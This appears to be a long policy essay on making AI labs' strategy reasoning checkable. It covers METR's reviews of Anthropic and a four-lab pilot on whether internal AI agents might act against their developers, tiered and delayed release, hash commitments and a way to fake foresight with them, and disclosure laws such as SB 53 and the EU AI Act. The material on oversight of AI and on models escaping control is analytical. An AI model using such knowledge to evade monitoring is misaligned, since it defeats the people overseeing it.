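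Giving reviewers more access did not mean that the public saw more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The new terms allowed METR to say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

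The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic also wrote privately that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it hid how close to two the company thought the figure was.

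### Four companies at once

In February 2026 METR began a pilot with four companies instead of one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. It covers 16 February to 16 March. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence.

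METR wrote a private report for each company. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* records that each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

These terms gave METR more freedom than its separate reviews for Anthropic that spring, which the company could have vetoed. The joint format also makes it harder for a company to pick a flattering moment or subject, because METR assesses all participants over the same month. But a company with more to hide could decline to take part.

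### How far the reviewer is independent

METR's reviews only partly qualify as outside scrutiny, because Anthropic chooses its reviewers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like that of employees and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request an outside review, but it hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

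The company also has a lot of influence over what reviewers examine. A reviewer of a risk report starts from the claims the company chose to make. During the autumn assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been especially useful to outsiders interested in strategy, because it would have compared the company's stated priorities with its actual use of computing power.

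METR does not depend on AI companies for money, but only those companies can give it access to their internal data. It says it has never accepted funding from them and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August 2026.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

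The complaint about social ties is fair, but the problem is hard to fix because many of the people who understand a leading AI company have worked at one or have friends there. Such ties don't always make a reviewer lenient. METR's staff includes Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI after warning that his team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. METR also discloses conflicts of interest. One member of the autumn team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

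Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisor away, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and it could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment. METR can't refuse a redaction, only tell readers that one exists and that it matters, and it admits that it could lose access to companies by criticising redactions. Employees who deal with a reviewer may have reason to be careful as well, since one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 was its technical contact for METR.

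All five reviews agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A timid reviewer would have agreed, but so would a strict one if the risk really was low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out 80 per cent confident that the risk is low. A strict reviewer would agree in 95 per cent of cases where it is low and 30 per cent where it isn't. After such a reviewer agrees, the reader's confidence should be

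(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 93 per cent.

A timid reviewer might agree in 99 per cent of cases where the risk is low and 80 per cent where it isn't. The same calculation then puts the chance that the risk is low at 0.792 ÷ 0.952, or about 83 per cent, so the reader has learned almost nothing. METR's criticisms are some evidence that it isn't timid. In May and October 2026 it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it said the models had plausibly crossed a threshold. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please the company would probably not have written any of this.

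Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to rely on its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and make it harder for companies to get away with friendly ones. She thinks METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face came fairly close to this standard, since a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could.

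The November assessment fell well short of it, as METR acknowledged. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. If the evidence has to stay secret, a second reviewer could examine it without first seeing METR's conclusions. Readers would then at least know whether two groups had interpreted it the same way.

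But each extra reviewer is another place secrets could leak from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, thieves stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

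### Reviewing a strategy memo

The August risk report contains some reasoning close to strategy. According to thezvi, it has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company, which is part of the company's case for building dangerous technology at all. METR's two reviews of the report covered misalignment and automated research instead. METR's expertise is in testing models, and reviewing the argument about benefits would require people who know how governments and rival companies behave.

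Suppose a company has an internal memo on whether to pause first, in the hope that two rivals will follow. A reviewer would have to separate the memo's facts from its forecasts and value judgements. The reviewer could check the facts using METR's procedure with little change. On the checklist, the company might have to confirm that no other internal analysis had reached the opposite conclusion, that no senior employee had objected in writing, and that no product deadline had influenced the recommendation. The reviewer could then ask employees about the same points without showing them the company's answers. The reviewer would also need the earlier drafts, to see which options the authors rejected.

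Nobody can verify a forecast when the company makes it, but reviewers can make their own. They should write down their probabilities before they see the company's, so that its figure doesn't influence them. If the company estimates in its memo that the rivals have a 20 per cent chance of following, and five independent reviewers put the chance between 30 and 45 per cent, the company may still be right, but readers will know that its figure was unusually low. Others could also score the reviewers' forecasts later.

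Value judgements are different, because a reviewer has no special authority to say how much a company should risk for the sake of a safer world. It can show how much the recommendation depends on them. Let p be the chance that the rivals follow, B the value of a shared pause and C the cost of pausing alone. Pausing first is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

B ÷ C > (1 − p) ÷ p.

With the company's forecast of 20 per cent, the benefit of a shared pause has to be more than four times the loss from a lone one to justify pausing. If the reviewers' middle forecast is 35 per cent, the threshold falls to about 1.9 times. Someone who puts the ratio at three would reject the pause on the company's forecast and accept it on the reviewers'. The reviewers could publish both thresholds without naming the rivals or revealing what the company knows about them, and readers could apply their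 own values.

The choice of reviewers would matter more than it does for a technical report, because reviewers who share a company's values may not notice its value judgements. A company could let a critic choose one reviewer, or ask a body it doesn't control to appoint them all. Each reviewer should be free to publish a dissent. The autumn assessment of Anthropic was not unanimous, and readers could not have learned that from a single verdict.

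Redactions would probably be harder to agree on too. In METR's first two reviews, the redacted passages were mostly technical details that had little effect on the conclusions. In a strategy memo, the most sensitive passage may be the main premise, such as an estimate of how far behind a rival is. The reviewer would need to be free to say that the conclusion depends on a redacted estimate, how strongly it does, and whether the evidence supports the estimate. If the company could veto that statement, readers would learn little from the review.

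A strategy reviewer would also lack the outside evidence that METR used in March and May. METR could agree with Anthropic despite weak arguments partly because the public had already used the model without a disaster. Public use can't test a decision to keep racing, so a reviewer who found the memo's evidence inadequate would usually have no other grounds for endorsing its conclusion.

Finally, the review would have to come before the decision. METR's first review took ten weeks, and its November verdict on Anthropic's July models came almost four months after the date it assessed. A review that late can still improve the next risk report, but when a memo is about whether to pause, the company may have to decide within a few weeks.

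## Release by tier, by delay and by time-stamped commitment

Instead of relying on a confidential reviewer, an organisation can show a document to a few groups now, publish it later, or publish a digital fingerprint of it without yet revealing the text. These methods cost less than a METR review, but each allows only part of the checking that publication would.

### Conjecture's three labels

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published its rules for tiered sharing, the *Internal Infohazard Policy*, in July 2022. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of advanced AI, such as code that trains neural networks faster. This includes the company's interest in a published technique, because news of that interest could draw others to it. The policy excludes risks to reputation, so staff can't use it to hide an embarrassing memo. It would apply to AI strategy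 work only if that work revealed something about building more capable AI.

Conjecture limits who knows each secret because larger groups are more likely to leak. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent.

Every project is labelled secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other research organisation. They may discuss a public project with anyone. Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely.

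A coordinator has access to all of these projects. Conjecture gave the job to its chief executive, Connor Leahy, and named three successors in order. The coordinator and each project's leader choose its label together when the project starts. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator must agree unless there is a good reason to refuse.

At Conjecture, the coordinator and every member of a project must agree before it moves from secret to private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before a private project becomes public. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, as the trusted outsiders. Staff can make a public project secret, but Conjecture warns that this may attract attention to the project.

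These rules make secrecy much easier to impose than to lift. Suppose each person independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to relax a label that no longer serves any purpose. For a secret project with five members and a coordinator, the chance that all six agree is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With 15 members and a coordinator, it falls to 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent. When Conjecture published the policy, one reader pointed out that the labels on secrets known to the most people are the hardest to relax, although those secrets are also the most likely to leak.

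### When the coordinator runs the company

Conjecture wanted Leahy, who directs the company, to know everything it was working on and everything it had chosen to avoid. A commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* replied that Leahy would then be the only person who knew every secret, with no one to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know them all.

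Another comment warned that a busy coordinator would slow everyone down. It proposed deadlines: a same-day answer about sharing a private project, two days for adding someone to a secret one, and five working days for a first opinion on changing a label.

If a company extended these rules to strategy, the chief executive would also have a conflict of interest. If an employee wrote a secret memo arguing that the chief executive's plan would fail, the chief executive, as coordinator, would settle any dispute about who else could read it, and could veto a new reader even if the whole team wanted one. Conjecture expects the coordinator to veto only on the basis of private information, which nobody else could check. The coordinator also decides whether a leak was deliberate, and a deliberate leak means immediate dismissal.

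Conjecture anticipated some of this. Its rules apply to senior managers too, and if Leahy were accused of leaking, the next person in line would judge the case, perhaps with outside help. But a deputy may find it hard to rule against the chief executive. The main worry with a strategy memo is also different, because the chief executive can keep critics from seeing it without breaking any rule. A company could avoid this by giving the coordinator's job to someone outside management or at another organisation.

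Conjecture also tells staff to share secret and private information aloud rather than in writing where possible. This prevents some leaks but leaves reviewers very little to read. If a company decides in conversation to keep racing, nobody can later check its stated reasons against those it had at the time. Strategy decisions and the reasons for them should therefore be written down, even if only a few people may read them.

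Because Conjecture published its rules, outsiders found several weaknesses in them without learning anything about its projects. An organisation with a secret strategy could also publish its rules. One commenter asked for a report after six months on how Conjecture's policy was working, but suspected that Conjecture would struggle to write one without leaking something.

### Review boards and private repositories

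Several people can share the coordinator's power. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues propose that each leading AI company set up a board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would read a proposed publication and recommend releasing all, part or none of it. Each company would decide whether the recommendations were binding. Boards would consider the most important releases of any kind, possibly including strategy documents. Wasil and colleagues thought the workload would be manageable because OpenAI listed only 18 publications for 2022 and most releases wouldn't need a full review.

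The members would be employees, though, and Wasil and colleagues admit that someone who opposed a release the company's leaders wanted might fear retaliation. A strategy memo may embarrass the leaders, so the pressure would more often be to withhold it. The proposed board would also weigh the company's commercial interests alongside catastrophic risk, so it could withhold a harmless memo for commercial reasons. It should at least record whether commercial interests or catastrophic risk decided each case. Wasil and colleagues allow boards to involve outsiders, and suggest that an independent organisation might eventually run them.

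Another proposal is a private repository for dangerous findings. Researchers would write up a finding, time-stamp it, add a short statement of why they were withholding it, and store it in encrypted form. When another team published something similar enough, the researchers would release their own version with the statement. They could then show that they had the idea first, although they would probably have to share the credit.

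This trigger makes sense for an algorithm, because hiding an idea protects little once someone else has published it, though deciding what counts as similar enough would take judgement. It would also work for a general strategic argument, such as a case for racing, that another group might publish. But no other group will publish a company's own reasons for rejecting a pause, so the memo that matters most could stay in the repository forever. A time limit would solve this only if it were compulsory, and Wasil and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it is. In their summary of the proposal, researchers publish after a set time, but in the full description they only have the option to.

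Their paper also contains a small mistake of the kind that open publication lets readers fix. It says that if 100 employees each have a 99.5 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance of a leak is 60 per cent. In fact, 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent is the chance that all of them keep it, so the chance of a leak is about 39 per cent. Their argument still holds, but a company that read the figure in a confidential memo might have restricted access more than it needed to.

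### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used tiered release for a plainly hazardous discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. An Axios article, which interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces these conversations back to the summer, so the discovery had stayed secret for months.

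On 2 December, the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, and two other government offices publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography in current use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but urged industry to upgrade. According to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, the NSA didn't specify which systems were affected or exactly what the companies had found. The companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

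Even this limited disclosure was useful, because people could act on it. Engineers can move to post-quantum cryptography, which was designed to resist quantum computers and rests on different mathematics, without knowing what is wrong with the older kind. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, says that after the announcement Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves and the price of bitcoin fell dramatically. Investors could not judge how much alarm the findings justified.

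Anthropic handled a less dangerous discovery more openly. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that in November the company privately shared some results on lattice cryptography, one of the foundations of post-quantum systems. It published them on 30 November. A short delay was enough because an attack based on the results would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer to threaten today's systems.

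That assessment comes from the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in disclosing discoveries but against slowing research. People who run affected systems may need time to repair them before attackers learn the details. But cryptography is trustworthy because independent experts have spent decades trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. If researchers stop looking, an adversary may find the next weakness first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

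Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement. But unnamed sources told Reuters that both companies and Google had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for such research and a right to see significant findings first. Sam Altman said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

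CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reports that 21 independent cryptographers have also organised to advise researchers on responsible disclosure. Their group resembles the board that Wasil and colleagues propose, except that no AI company runs the group. It is too new to judge, as GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) reported on 30 November that the group's first statement was still pending.

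All of this concerns technical findings, and the approach works poorly for strategy. If a company announced only that it had a secret memo against pausing, readers would have no equivalent of switching to safer software, and they would need to know the memo's reasons. The cryptography case does include the strategic question of whether to pause the research at all. Officials and companies could explain their answer in general terms without describing any weaknesses, as Goldwasser did for hers. So far the public has learned about the pause mainly from anonymous sources.

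### Delayed release

If a document will become less dangerous with time, its author can promise to publish it later. The promise means little unless it ties publication to a date or an event, such as the end of a treaty negotiation. It also needs to name someone other than the author who must publicly justify any extension.

Security researchers have used deadlines like this for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. It allows about two more weeks if a fix is nearly ready. In 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. The deadline puts pressure on software makers because Project Zero controls it. A company that sets a deadline for its own memo can move it, so someone outside the company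 should hold a copy and have the right to publish it.

Governments use much longer delays. Under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2009, an American official who classified a document was supposed to set a date or event for its release, usually within ten years. Most classified records of lasting historical value became public automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtained an exemption. Under automatic release, those who want secrecy have to act to keep it. The wartime patent orders that Gross studied stayed in force until officials lifted them, which they tended not to do.

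An automatic release date can still fail if extensions are easy to get. Suppose a memo comes up for release every three months, and the person in charge grants an extension nine times out of ten. The chance that it is still unpublished after eight reviews (two years) is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. Limiting the number of extensions would prevent this.

The more serious danger is that the delay outlasts the decision. Suppose a company writes a memo on whether to pause and has to decide in 16 weeks. METR's first review of a risk report took ten weeks. If critics of the memo need as long, the company has to publish it within

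16 − 10 = 6 weeks.

With a 90-day delay, outsiders would see the memo about three weeks before the company acted on it. With a six-month delay, they would first see it ten weeks afterward.

Wasil and colleagues point out that an organisation can always publish later but can never take a publication back. That favours waiting when the material is a dangerous algorithm. But a company that waits until it has carried out a decision can no longer get criticism in time to shape it. In the formula for a single decision to publish, V, the value of a correction, drops sharply once the company has made the decision being criticised, while H, the harm, may hardly have changed.

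Companies should therefore set the release date by counting back from the decision. If publishing the memo would still be dangerous on that date, a confidential reviewer can check it before the decision and the public can read it later. Late publication would still help other companies facing the same choice, and it would show whether the reviewer had missed anything.

### Committing to a hidden text

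While a memo stays hidden, its author could rewrite it to look wiser. The English physicist Robert Hooke faced a similar problem in the 1670s. He wanted credit for a discovery about springs without revealing it yet, so he published the letters *ceiiinosssttuv*. He later rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis*, Latin for "as the extension, so the force". Anyone can check that the two match by counting letters. Wasil and colleagues tell this story with a different Latin phrase, which can't be right because it contains a *p* and a *d*, and Hooke's letters include neither.

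A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose more securely. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, which is always 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in a long memo produces a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its fingerprint, or to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

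The author first adds a long random string to the memo and then calculates

fingerprint = SHA-256(random string + memo).

The author publishes the fingerprint somewhere that preserves the date and can't be edited by the author, such as a newspaper or several independent archives. On the release date, the author publishes the memo and the random string. Anyone can then repeat the calculation. If the result matches the fingerprint, the memo existed when the fingerprint appeared and nobody has altered it since.

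The random string stops rivals from guessing the hidden text. Without it, a rival who knew the text was either "we will pause" or "we will not pause" could hash both sentences and see which one matched. A 256-bit random string has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which is too many to try.

Hash-based commitments are probably still safe after the December findings. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, and one of those standards relies on hash functions, including SHA-256. An author who wants a commitment to last for decades could publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions.

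### How to cheat, and how to stop it

Suppose a strategist is forecasting whether, by the end of next year, a rival company will pause, Congress will pass a licensing law, and China will accept inspections. These three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. The strategist writes a memo for each combination and publishes each memo's fingerprint, perhaps in different places. When the year ends, the rival has not paused, Congress has passed the law, and China has refused inspections. The strategist reveals the memo that matches and never mentions the other seven.

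A strategist can fake foresight on three yes-or-no questions by publishing fingerprints of all eight possible sets of answers, then revealing only the set that proves correct. The fingerprint matches and the date is real. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right only one time in eight, so the strategist looks perceptive, but this method succeeds every time. Readers can't expose it, because the random strings that protect honest authors also stop readers from working out which predictions the other seven fingerprints represent.

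Adding more forecasts doesn't solve the problem. Covering every combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions takes 1,024 memos, and 20 questions take about a million, but a computer can write and hash a million short memos very quickly. The strategist doesn't have to publish all the hashes, because a standard technique combines any number of them into one and later lets the author prove that a single memo was included without showing the rest.

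The remedy is a numbered public register in which the author must reveal the full text behind every entry. Each entry would give the date, the general subject, the text's fingerprint and the deadline for revealing it. A combined fingerprint would count as revealed only when the author had published every text it covers. Consecutive numbers would make a missing entry obvious, and if each entry included the fingerprint of the one before, nobody could remove or change an old entry without invalidating all the later ones. If the author missed the deadline for an entry, it would count as a wrong forecast.

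Under these rules the strategist would have to reveal all eight memos. On each question four of them would be right and four wrong, which is no better than chance. The strategist could still try to keep a second register under another name, so an independent organisation should run the register and readers should ignore any forecast not recorded in it.

Compulsory opening could force an author to publish something that is still dangerous. The author could instead open the entry only to a confidential reviewer, who would check the fingerprint, score the forecasts and record the result in the register. This exception should be rare, or authors would use it to hide their failures.

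Even an honest commitment shows only that a text existed, not that anyone believed it or used it to make a decision. Outsiders also can't find mistakes in the text until the author reveals it. If *AI 2027* had come with only a 64-character fingerprint of its timing model, titotal could not have examined the code.

Mathematicians have a stronger tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces readers that a statement is true without showing them why. Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* reports that some now use it to hide results. But it can't support the main claims in a strategy memo, such as how a rival would respond to a pause, because those claims can't be proved mathematically.

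A time-stamped commitment is most useful for scoring forecasts later, but readers can only score forecasts that events can settle. If a company decides not to pause because it predicts that its rivals wouldn't follow, readers can never score that prediction, even after the company publishes the memo, because the pause that would have tested it never happened.

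## Disclosure through law, courts and whistleblowers

Confidential reviews, release dates and time-stamped commitments all depend on an organisation agreeing to use them, whereas laws and courts can force disclosure. A company with an internal memo on whether to pause AI development may have to publish some related documents, send others to a regulator, and hand over more if someone sues. But legislators wrote most of these duties with dangerous models in mind, so the duties seldom cover the memo itself.

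### California's SB 53

One such law is *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

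The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and when it uses outside assessors. The subject closest to strategy is how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. A company can comply without saying whether it would ever pause, what it expects its rivals to do or why it is building the technology.

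A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This could force a company to explain why it dropped a promise to pause, but only if the promise was in the framework. Anthropic's old commitment to pause was in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which is separate from its compliance framework. Anthropic explained why it dropped the commitment anyway, but another company could put its strategic promises in a voluntary policy and drop them without giving reasons.

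SB 53 lets a company make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but not to avoid embarrassment. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check the redactions. The rules also cover only documents that the company publishes to comply with the law, so a company that never mentions its pause memo in those documents has nothing to redact or explain.

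Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could matter for strategy, because a company that uses AI to speed up its research may pull far ahead without releasing anything. But the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need may read them. The legislature argued that publication might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will give the legislature anonymised annual totals for serious incidents, but the law doesn't require a similar report on internal use.

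SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the part of the law most likely to expose strategy reasoning, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company told the public that the risk from its next model was negligible while its internal memo on whether to pause development put the risk at 5 per cent, the memo would be evidence of a possible violation, and the state attorney general could demand it in a lawsuit. If the memo contained only the argument that rivals would ignore a pause, it would not contradict the public statement and could stay private.

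Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just large enough to face the main duties, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

### What European officials can read

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It places extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

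The Act and the code send most documents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission:

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation on how the company built and tested the model | Full document on request | Nothing required |
| Summary of training data | The published summary | The same summary |
| Safety and security framework | Full text | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
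| Model report on a particular model's risks | Full text, normally by the time of release | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Reports of serious incidents | Full report | Nothing required |

The documents for the AI Office contain more strategy reasoning than any document SB 53 requires. A signatory has to estimate in its framework when it will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of its existing ones. It also has to justify accepting the remaining risk in the model report, say what would make that justification fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead. An official could later compare the forecasts with events and the stated reasons with the company's conduct.

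These duties still concern the risks of particular models. A company doesn't have to explain why it prefers racing over a joint pause, or what it would accept in a treaty. It may also omit commercially sensitive information from the public summaries, along with anything that would weaken its safeguards if published.

The AI Office is independent in a way that METR is not, because companies neither choose it nor control its access. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the AI Office must protect trade secrets, so if its staff found a bad assumption in a company's forecast, outsiders might never learn of the objection or be able to judge the company's answer.

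### The White House Accord and Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI) with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately light-touch pact that Trump called "morally binding". The administration announced no means of enforcing it.

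*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The auditors report to that committee, and none of the layers requires anyone to publish what they find.

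The White House announced the accord's first dates on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

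Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude its biggest risks from the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is valid. Even a strict auditor would only check whether the controls work, so a company with a reckless strategy could still pass.

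Congress has not yet passed any of the three main proposals for regulating the most capable AI, Transformer reported on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to assess models, and those evaluators might come across strategy memos.

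Outsiders also want to read the government's own reasoning about AI strategy. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the administration to release its framework for overseeing advanced AI, arguing that Congress needed it to write legislation. Freedom of information law may not help, because agencies can withhold the advice and drafts behind a decision for 25 years after they are written.

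### What investors learn

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about the risks and plans that matter to its value. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A definite plan to stop training if two rivals also stopped would affect future revenue, so investors might have a right to know about it even though SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish it.

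But lawyers write these documents largely to protect the company from lawsuits. A long list of everything that could go wrong doesn't show how likely the company thinks each outcome is, or how much risk it would accept to stay ahead. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Anthropic's statement that autonomous abilities "could increase the potential for harm", which gives a critic little to work with.

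### Which concerns an employee may report

SB 53 may protect an employee who has read the pause memo and believes the company is making a terrible mistake, depending on their job, what they report and whom they tell.

The law's special protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities would qualify, but an economist or a policy adviser might not, even if they understood the memo better. Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

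A qualifying employee must then have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53's rules for developers or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Evidence that the company plans to release a particular model despite its ability to escape its controls would probably be enough. A memo that contradicts the company's public statements about risk might also be enough.

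SB 53 probably doesn't protect an employee who reports only a belief that racing is unwise, even if the employee is right that the strategy endangers everyone. The law doesn't define "specific" danger, but it ties catastrophic risk to a single incident involving a model. The harm from racing might instead come from many companies cutting corners over several years, and no law forbids a company to race.

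The permitted recipients are the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, and a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The company's officers and directors must see the reports every quarter, except any report in which they are accused.

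Journalists, academics and outside evaluators are not on the list, so SB 53 would probably not protect conversations with METR by the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. The law also gives former staff no general right to criticise a company in public. Until 2024, OpenAI tried to prevent such criticism through its exit agreements.

If a company punishes an employee for a protected report, the employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This helps the employee because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

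European law is somewhat broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the Act's rules without literally breaking them. They also protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act in time, or when the public is in imminent danger. But these rules, too, would usually not cover a lawful strategy that an employee merely thinks is unwise.

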